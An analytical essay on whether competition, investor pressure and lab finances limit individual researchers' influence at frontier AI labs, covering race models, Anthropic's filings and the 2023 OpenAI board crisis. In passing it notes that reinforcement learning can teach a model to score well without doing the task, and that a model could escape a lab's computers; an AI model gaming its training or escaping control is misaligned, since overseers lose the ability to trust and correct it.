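# Race dynamics and investor pressure as limits on individual researchers' influence at AI labs

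## The objection, stated premise by premise

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta and SpaceXAI compete with them. Some researchers and engineers join these companies because they fear that a future model could help someone build a biological weapon or could act outside human control. They hope that careful people on the staff will make the company's decisions more careful. The standing objection is that competition and finance, not individual employees, determine what a lab trains and releases. If that is right, a lab that slows down for safety loses its place to a rival, and one researcher changes nothing.

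Most of the argument concerns four decisions. One is when to start pretraining, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text or code in a very large body of data. A run ties up a large share of the lab's chips, so its start date largely determines when the next generation of models arrives. In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next run until January at the earliest, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

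The lab then chooses how much reinforcement learning to do. The model attempts tasks, human raters or a program score the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. This stage helps turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can work through a long task. It can also teach the model to score well without doing the task.

Next is internal deployment, in which staff can use a finished model, including for research on its successor, well before customers see it. Public deployment is release to customers. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes choices of both kinds that Anthropic made in 2026. The company says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. It also held its Mythos model back from February to June. The safeguards around all four decisions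 are tests for dangerous abilities, filters against misuse, and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### The four premises

Set out in order, the objection runs as follows.

1. Rivals overtake a lab that slows down alone.
2. Investors and the need for revenue prevent a lab's leaders from accepting that outcome, even if they would like to.
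3. The lab's choices therefore come out the same whoever its staff are.
4. An insider therefore has no choice of consequence to make.

Many people inside the labs acknowledge the pressure behind premise 1. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research and describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives, Sharma and Monalisa explained in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that a company can see the danger of haste and still conclude that it cannot slow down because a competitor will not. Every company may therefore think it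 is acting responsibly even though the race as a whole is reckless.

A lab that cares about safety has a further reason to keep going. RogerDearnaley gave illustrative numbers for it in a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post about Anthropic's delay. Suppose a lab's leaders think things have about an 80% chance of going right if they build quickly, and about 60% if someone else does. By their estimate, stopping while others continue lowers the odds. The reasoning depends on the leaders trusting their own lab more than its rivals, here by 20 points.

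That opinion is open to doubt. Zarkesh (2026) led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* about three months after leaving. He argues that the company has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more charitably it judges them, the harder it is to defend its own speed on safety grounds. So premise 1 describes a real pressure, which comes partly from what each lab believes about the others. Researchers use formal models of races to study when a lab that slows down alone makes anyone safer, which is a harder question than whether it loses ground.

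In support of premise 2, Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 ahead of a stock market listing that raised $81 billion, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Lawyers write risk factors to be comprehensive, so the passage is weak evidence about how investors would react, but it does establish that the company sees a commercial downside to safety measures. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024), a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, makes the general point that every leading lab faces the same commercial pressure to build more powerful systems quickly, which pushes the labs to behave more alike.

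"Closer together" is a weaker claim than "the same", the wording of premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 imply limits on how far a lab can depart from its rivals, but premise 3 follows only if those limits leave a single course of action. 80,000 Hours itself expects a good deal of variation in how seriously companies take catastrophic risk, because the views of leaders and employees influence the trade-offs.

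Zarkesh's account of Anthropic gives some support to the tighter reading. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work on making models more powerful) at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He found it disturbing how high the bar was for any decision that risked falling behind. Yet he also credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including the delayed run and the move of a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. One former employee's recollection cannot settle how tight the limits are, but the company must have had some room to make those sacrifices.

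The step to premise 4 also assumes that competition determines every important choice. Rivals will punish a six-month halt, but it is much less clear that they can punish a two-day test or a change in how a model responds when a user asks for help with a weapon.

### Rogero's essay

Joe Rogero's essay *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025) states the objection most plainly. Rogero works with the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. When software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier lab, he always says no.

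On his account the most reckless driver sets the pace. An insider who wanted to steer a lab would have to meet four conditions:

- win a position of influence in an organisation that already favours acceleration;
- avoid coming round to the organisation's view;
- push the whole organisation against its economic incentives;
- withstand the backlash for long enough to make a difference.

Rogero thinks people have already tried this and the incentives proved stronger. His evidence is OpenAI, where many of the staff one might call safety-focused eventually left, some because they lacked support.

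He also argues against other routes to influence. Research meant for safety tends to help a lab scale up. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, began as a way to control models and became a breakthrough in making marketable chatbots. He rates whistleblowing a little higher, but he expects labs to keep the most sensitive information for senior staff. A whistleblower also gets only one chance and has to find evidence that outsiders will recognise as alarming.

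The argument has force because an insider must meet all four conditions to succeed. However, Rogero assigns no probabilities to them, and a run of departures from one company is weak evidence for a rule about all companies. His reply also doesn't refute the claim he sets out to answer, that an insider can influence a lab's decisions. He replies that nobody entering the field now will be in a position to slow the development of superhuman AI. Both could be true, since a lab makes many decisions that have little to do with speed.

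### Three claims that people run together

Rogero's essay, like most versions of the objection, contains three claims, each of which can be true while the other two are false. The *pace claim* is that insiders cannot change how fast development goes. The *safeguard claim* is that they cannot change the precautions a lab takes. The *net-harm claim* is that their work makes things worse on balance.

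The pace claim alone does not rule out influence over safeguards. In the summer of 2023 Anthropic created a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying more capable models to stronger precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year, apparently under its influence, according to 80,000 Hours. Staff who drafted such a policy changed the safeguards at three companies without slowing any of them, and nothing in this account suggests that they did net harm. The part most directly about speed was Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which Zarkesh points out the company has since removed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access, but left common limits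 on the rate of progress to a step that requires other companies and, for some measures, government support.

An invented case isolates the safeguard claim better than any real one. In it, employees persuade a lab to start a pretraining run two months late, but the lab does nothing useful with the time and then trains the model with exactly the tests and security it had planned. The employees have changed the pace but not the safeguards, and they have done no harm unless a less careful rival gains from the delay. The nearest real evidence for the claim is OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to this work. Several senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly because the team had not received it, and 80,000 Hours records that OpenAI then dissolved the team. The team's failure to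 win resources for a safeguard was serious, but it doesn't show whether the same people could have influenced the pace.

In his letter, Zarkesh makes the net-harm claim without the objection's other premises. He accepts that Anthropic has set precedents for safety, published valuable research and delayed a training run, so in his view it has affected both safeguards and pace. He still finds its overall impact hard to justify, because it pushed the frontier forward, put pressure on OpenAI and Google to race towards self-improving AI, and hampered cooperation through its hawkish view of competitors and of China. He is judging a company, and the balance may be different for an individual, but an individual's good influence can also coexist with a larger harmful effect.

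The pace claim and the net-harm claim are also in tension. If one employee cannot affect the speed of development, they cannot speed it up, which removes the main way a job at a lab does harm. Rogero holds both claims, which is consistent only if a researcher can speed up development by working with a lab's incentives but cannot slow it down by working against them. That is quite plausible. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is a real bottleneck for the labs, as 80,000 Hours observes, though how much one hire adds depends on who would have taken the job instead. But if influence is lopsided in this way, it is false that one researcher changes nothing, and what matters is the kind of work they do.

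### The case for joining

80,000 Hours recommends against most roles at frontier companies because their main effect is to speed up development. It makes an exception for roles aimed directly at risk: alignment research (making models do what their developers intend), security, and the design of release policies. Such work can reduce danger even at a company that is increasing it overall, and it benefits from access to the newest models and the people who run them. A co-founder of the charity's largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, which the charity's review of these jobs discloses. Even so, the review's overall recommendation is "it's complicated", and it says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

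In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team argues that safety research matters only if it affects an important system that a company deploys. An outsider's idea has to reach the people who build the system, convince them and change what they do, whereas inside the lab, making that case is part of a manager's job. The researcher concedes that changing an organisation is probably far harder than newcomers expect, citing the OpenAI departures that Rogero also has in mind, but thinks an employee may still change the views of their own team. The two sides therefore largely agree about the facts but differ over whether team-level influence is worth having. The same question underlies the idea that even ten concerned employees could matter at a careless lab.

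Some people have since acted on this reasoning. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced in late 2025 that he would help design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model. This work on what a model values and how it behaves can succeed without Anthropic delaying any training.

80,000 Hours puts more weight on influence in its newest material than it did in its review. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* tells employees at frontier companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon", and reports that OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities prompted clarifications and commitments. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode from late 2026, Wiblin calls the record of such pressure remarkable given the effort that has gone into it. His explanations are that many people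 at the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing staff who decide they work for the villains. If he is right, competition gives employees leverage over their employers, because labs compete for talent as well as for customers.

He also reports how precarious that hold can be. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings, and by their account gave each a different reason. The company later alleged a larger breach of trust without saying what it was, and Wiblin cites reporting in the *Wall Street Journal* that traces the dismissals to a leak. If OpenAI was punishing dissent, this is the backlash that Rogero's insider has to withstand, but if the three leaked confidential material, the case is much weaker evidence of what happens to employees who object through internal channels.

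## Why a lab that slows alone may gain no safety: models of the race

Whether a lab that slows alone makes anyone safer depends on what its rivals do next. Researchers have studied this part of premise 1 with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) sets out a simple model of an AI race that later papers still build on.

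### How much safety a lead buys

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability, c, is how fast its talent and money would let it build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

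A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, not how careless it thinks its rivals are.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by some lead and chooses a safety level s. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that at s(1 − e). Alternatively, the follower can cut its own precautions to just below s − lead, which makes up the difference in capability and wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s − lead, so undercutting is worth almost exactly s − lead. The follower gains by undercutting if

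s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, s = min(1, lead/e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, where the lead is the gap between the top two, but they don't show the follower's calculation. With an enmity of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
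|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

For a lead of 0.1, the table gives a safety level of 0.2. At that level, staying behind is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the follower. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, which is also worth 0.1, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader had chosen 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.3 and cutting safety just enough to win would be worth nearly 0.5, so the follower would cut. If the two teams disliked each other twice as much, the safety level for every lead in the table would be half as high.

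The formula implies that two tied teams take no precautions, which is plainly false of today's closely matched labs, so these figures aren't forecasts. But the mechanism carries over to real labs, where a leader's freedom to be careful depends on how far ahead it is and on how badly the runner-up wants to win.

### When the leader holds back anyway

The formula describes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. A lab that slows unilaterally leaves that equilibrium, and the effect depends on whether its rival adjusts. With a lead of 0.1, as before, the follower in equilibrium has already cut its safety to 0.1, just short of the cut it needs to win. If the leader then raises its own safety from 0.2 to 0.6 and the follower stays at 0.1, the follower wins and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. This is the most damaging case of premise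 1, because the careful lab loses and the world is slightly worse off.

The result changes if the leader publicly commits in advance to a safety level of 0.6. The follower then needs to cut its safety only to just under 0.5 to win, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50%. The leader loses the race but is better off by its own values, since it values the rival's 50% chance of success at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.2 for winning recklessly. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, which depends on having only two teams. If a third team is level with the follower, those two undercut each other as soon as the leader drops back, and their safety falls to zero. Since at least five companies now compete at or near the frontier, the two-team result gives little reason to expect that slowing alone would improve safety.

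### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with those that know only their own and those that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

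| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row here. Armstrong and colleagues find one exception. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

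In this model, the race is always safest when teams can't tell how close it is, because they then have less reason to take risks. When capabilities are public, a leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens often. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

That conclusion is in tension with the case for letting outside evaluators into labs. It comes from a model in which each team chooses only once, so learning about a rival can only show how close the race is. If labs can watch what a rival does and respond, information has a second use, which the newer models focus on.

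### When both firms can slow down and speed up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from a full stop (0) to racing (1). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and public institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end all their profits, and this chance does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

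The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster the firms face if both race. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing (advancing no faster than the threshold). That expression is the profit growth the two firms would give up by pacing together, so at this level of risk they prefer racing even to an agreement to pace that both kept. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. A firm slightly ahead then gains by holding back for a while, even if its rival never slows.

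Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and this is the case most relevant to premise 1. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold moves at half of racing speed, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Per unit of current profit, racing is worth 0.345 to each firm, while pacing together is worth 0.40 by the paper's formula, about 16% more. But a leader that slows while its rival races, then resumes racing once the rival has caught up, gets only 0.340, having given up its lead for a short safe interval.

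In this range, a lab that slows is overtaken if rivals are expected to race, but not if they are expected to reciprocate. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can sustain reciprocity, with each firm pacing as long as the other has done so and racing forever after any breach. Premise 1 then describes a coordination failure that a credible agreement could repair, not a fixed feature of competition.

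Pacing is easier to sustain when the safety threshold moves faster, because the gap between the safe speed and the racing speed is smaller. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.4 and the other values are as before. If the threshold moves at half of racing speed, racing is the only equilibrium. If it moves at three-quarters of racing speed, both racing and pacing are equilibria for hazards between 0.25 and 0.5, which includes 0.4. Better safety research can therefore slow a race as well as make its products safer. But it does not guarantee a slower race, because when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk even if safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

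Fudenberg and Koh's other result is that, at intermediate risk, pacing collapses if rivals take too long to detect cheating. Firms deploy models internally before releasing them, so a rival sees a breach of a pacing arrangement only after a delay. During that delay, the firm that cheats builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing in response. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. This makes Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators look more useful than a gesture by one company otherwise would, though it shortens the delay only for rivals watching Anthropic.

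Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging about transparency. Firms can stop only once and for good, and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, one equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster news can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In a numerical example, two firms that give each other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop can halt together on a known date while news is slow. They lose that option as news speeds up, and a unilateral stop becomes worthwhile only when news travels about four times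 faster still.

Both models include only two firms and assume that only the most advanced system creates risk. Under that assumption, if the leader stops and a rival passes it, the leader's restraint no longer reduces the risk.

### How much one lab's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of these effects. In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. The first lab to finish has the best odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three.

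Gan's central measure is how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk of catastrophe before a lab accepts it. If one rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because their only loss would be receiving their money later. A racing lab requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points compensate for the same wait, and another 0.5 arise because each lab bears only a third of the risk that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 arise because each month of delay lowers the lab's odds of winning the prize.

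In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%, but they do so by cutting capability research to 0.06% of their computing power, which nearly halts it. A milder rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would leave the chance at 47%.

If one lab alone adopts the near-halt, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes directly from the restrained lab's own systems, since Gan's formulas would put the risk at about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed at all. The restrained lab would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to roughly one in a hundred.

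Unilateral restraint therefore gains some safety in Gan's model, but none in Fudenberg and Koh's models once a rival has taken the lead. The models differ in where they assume the risk comes from. If a catastrophe could begin at any lab that runs a dangerous system, each lab that holds back removes one source of risk, whereas if only the most capable system matters, the next lab's system poses the danger instead. Theft of a model's weights or a model's escape from a lab's computers fits Gan's assumption fairly well, while a disaster that depends on reaching some level of capability for the first time fits Fudenberg and Koh's.

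Gan's magnitudes deserve less confidence than the ordering. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as an illustration. He also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the contest's large role follows partly from his assumption. That role also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after correcting the labs' failure to count each other's risk closes only 39%.

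At a starting risk of 25%, the same shares are 69% and 20%. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. When the starting risk is below about 12%, the labs in his model don't choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest is. So someone who accepts the survey figures can't use this model to explain why the labs race.

The number of labs affects his results much as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. By Gan's account, a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors reaches a similar conclusion. It holds the industry's total resources fixed and finds that splitting them among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as a static game in the tradition of Armstrong and colleagues. Each firm makes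 only one decision, so the model shares the limits of other races in which firms can't respond to each other.

### What the assumptions carry

*Winner takes all.* In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner gets everything and the smallest advantage decides who wins. Commercial AI doesn't work quite like that, since customers can switch to an AI model released later. In Gan's model, a lab's odds of winning improve gradually, and a lab with a one-year head start over two level rivals wins 55% of the time. When he halves the importance of arriving early, the share of computing power that labs put into research falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When he doubles it, the share rises to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. The force of premise 1 therefore depends heavily on how decisive an early arrival is, which nobody has measured.

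In a model with a single contest, a lab that loses has no further decisions to make. Real labs release model after model, and a company that is late with one can lead with the next. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) keeps a final goal but divides the race into many rounds, and in each round the teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that is careful for one round loses only part of that round's income. Repeated rounds also let rivals reward restraint and punish a lack of it, which is how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing. But repetition does not remove the pressure. In a laboratory version with many rounds, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices came partly from a fear of falling behind. Real rivals' responses to the pauses of 2026 are better evidence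 than any of these games.

*To regulate or not* (2019) and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model, both assume that safer development is always slower. The 2019 paper also assumes that it is more expensive. Precautions do sometimes slow a developer down, since a month of testing delays a release by a month. But Rogero's own example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, suggests that some precautions may put a developer at no disadvantage, or may even help it.

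Suppose, in the lead formula, that each unit of safety reduces a team's capability by k units instead of one. The follower must then cut its safety by lead/k to catch up, and the same comparison as before gives the leader a safety level of lead/(k × e), up to the limit of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 when k is 1, 0.4 when k is 0.5, and 1 when k is 0.2. In this case, a researcher who reduces the capability lost to a precaution by a factor of five does as much for safety as a lead five times as long would. At an exact tie, the formula still gives a safety level of zero.

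Gan also finds that safety work reduces risk during a race, although labs respond to it by racing faster. In his model, if every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54% even after the labs speed up. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%, compared with 63% if the labs had not sped up. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between about a quarter and a third of the benefit, so safety work keeps most of its value even though no lab slows down. This is evidence that the pace claim does not settle the safeguard claim. However, the extra safety work in the model uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers, and Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. Unlike a company with investors, his labs can therefore expand safety research without losing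 anything.

*Labs as single agents.* Each of these models treats a lab as one decision-maker with fixed aims, with no staff who disagree, refuse a task or leave for a competitor. The models can therefore support premise 1, that rivals constrain a lab, but not premise 3, that the lab would make the same choices whoever worked there. They take as given several quantities that employees plausibly affect, including the cost of a precaution, the speed of safety research and how quickly outsiders learn what a lab has built.

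A lab's aims may also depend on who works there. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cares about a disaster only because it ends the firm's profits. They note that if firms counted any of the harm to the rest of society, pacing would be easier to sustain and firms would race in fewer circumstances. How much of that harm a lab's leaders count depends partly on who they are and whom they listen to, which the models do not account for.

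## How investors and revenue limit what a lab can do

Real labs, unlike those in Gan's model, depend on money from customers and investors. According to Premise 2, this dependence would stop a lab's leaders from accepting a loss of position. Company filings, voting rules and share prices can help test part of that claim. They provide evidence about a lab's slack, meaning the delay or cost it can accept for safety without losing its position or funding.

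### Paying for compute before it earns anything

The chips and data centres that train and run AI models take a long time to build, and suppliers want a committed buyer before they start. A lab therefore signs for computing capacity well before it has the customers to pay for it. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a competitor, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The SpaceXAI deal alone costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has been delivered.

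Customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use and can stop at any time. Anthropic told investors that this mismatch could strain its cash and make it more likely to default on its financing if growth slowed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Growth depends heavily on having a competitive new model, since business customers can often switch to a rival's model with modest changes to their software. Anthropic's 2026 results give some evidence of this. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several releases, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer,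 so the link between model quality and revenue is plausible but unproven.

Slower growth then lowers the price at which a lab can sell shares, so it has to give up more of the company to raise the same sum. The shares it offers recruits are also worth less. A late training run can therefore leave a lab with less compute for the next one.

Anthropic's figures in the table come from its amended prospectus and its share offering, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's figures are a year older. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the revenue and compute figures in a social media post in November 2025, and the valuation comes from a sale of employees' shares that October.

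| | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | OpenAI, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion in the third quarter | Above $20 billion a year, expected by the end of 2025 |
| Compute commitments | About $895 billion, nearly all for compute, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months | About $1.4 trillion over eight years |
| Valuation | About $1.1 trillion at the offer price, or $1.5 trillion counting shares promised to staff and others | $500 billion |

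Anthropic describes its third-quarter figures as unaudited, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German analysis of its shares, and Altman's figures were his own estimates as chief executive. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so Anthropic's results for 2025 and earlier are more reliable. The total for commitments also depends on what is included. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $475 billion for agreements on compute capacity alone, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

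Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months overstates its difficulties, because most of it is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss in the same period was about $1.3 billion, yet its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, partly because companies often record sales and expenses at a different time from when the money changes hands.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth came from new models, and a six-week delay pushed future growth of the same size back by six weeks, revenue would be roughly $2.5 billion a quarter lower than without the delay until the company caught up. The gap would be larger if some customers left for good.

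Anthropic can afford a short halt. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November listing and a private share sale raised roughly $105 billion more. Together these are more than three times the commitments due within a year. A two-year halt would be much harder to afford, because total commitments are about 13 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and only rapid growth or new capital can cover them. OpenAI's commitments in late 2025 were about 70 times its annual revenue, although they stretched over eight years and its partners were to finance part of the construction. On these figures, a well-funded lab can afford to halt for weeks or months, and a lab that must raise money soon can afford less.

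### OpenAI's board against its investors and staff

The clearest conflict between a lab's board and its investors and employees took place at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to the mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit, not to shareholders. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

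On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft heard of the decision only minutes before the public did.

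When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group.

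On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed at first, and soon more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

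Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer seat, and the share sale went ahead early in 2024.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody outvoted it or took it to court. But it could not make the staff stay, and without them it would have had little to govern. The directors withstood the investors for three days and gave way the day after employees signed a letter threatening to leave, which suggests that investor pressure alone would not have been enough. Yet the letter was a serious threat largely because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, giving them compute, salaries and the chance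 to stay with their colleagues. Without that offer, the 700 employees would each have had to look for a job separately. The directors therefore faced pressure from investors and staff together, and they also knew that if OpenAI collapsed, much of its work would probably continue at Microsoft.

The pending sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, but many were also loyal to him, and the board never properly explained itself to them. The board might have done better if it had documented its complaint and chosen a successor the staff trusted.

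The crisis is also weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because the directors weren't trying to slow anything down. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner disputed part of that account in a podcast interview two months later, accusing Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Either way, the case shows what happens when a board dismisses a popular chief executive, and we can only infer what would happen if a board ordered a delay.

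It does count against premise 4. Altman and Brockman were on the six-person board, so the other side needed all four of its votes, including Sutskever's. One researcher's decision therefore mattered a great deal, but he reversed it within three days, when almost everyone he worked with opposed it.

### What shareholders and trustees can block

Investors later used the terms of their funding to push OpenAI towards a more conventional structure. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years, and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could reduce its contribution to a 2025 round if the restructuring was late. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

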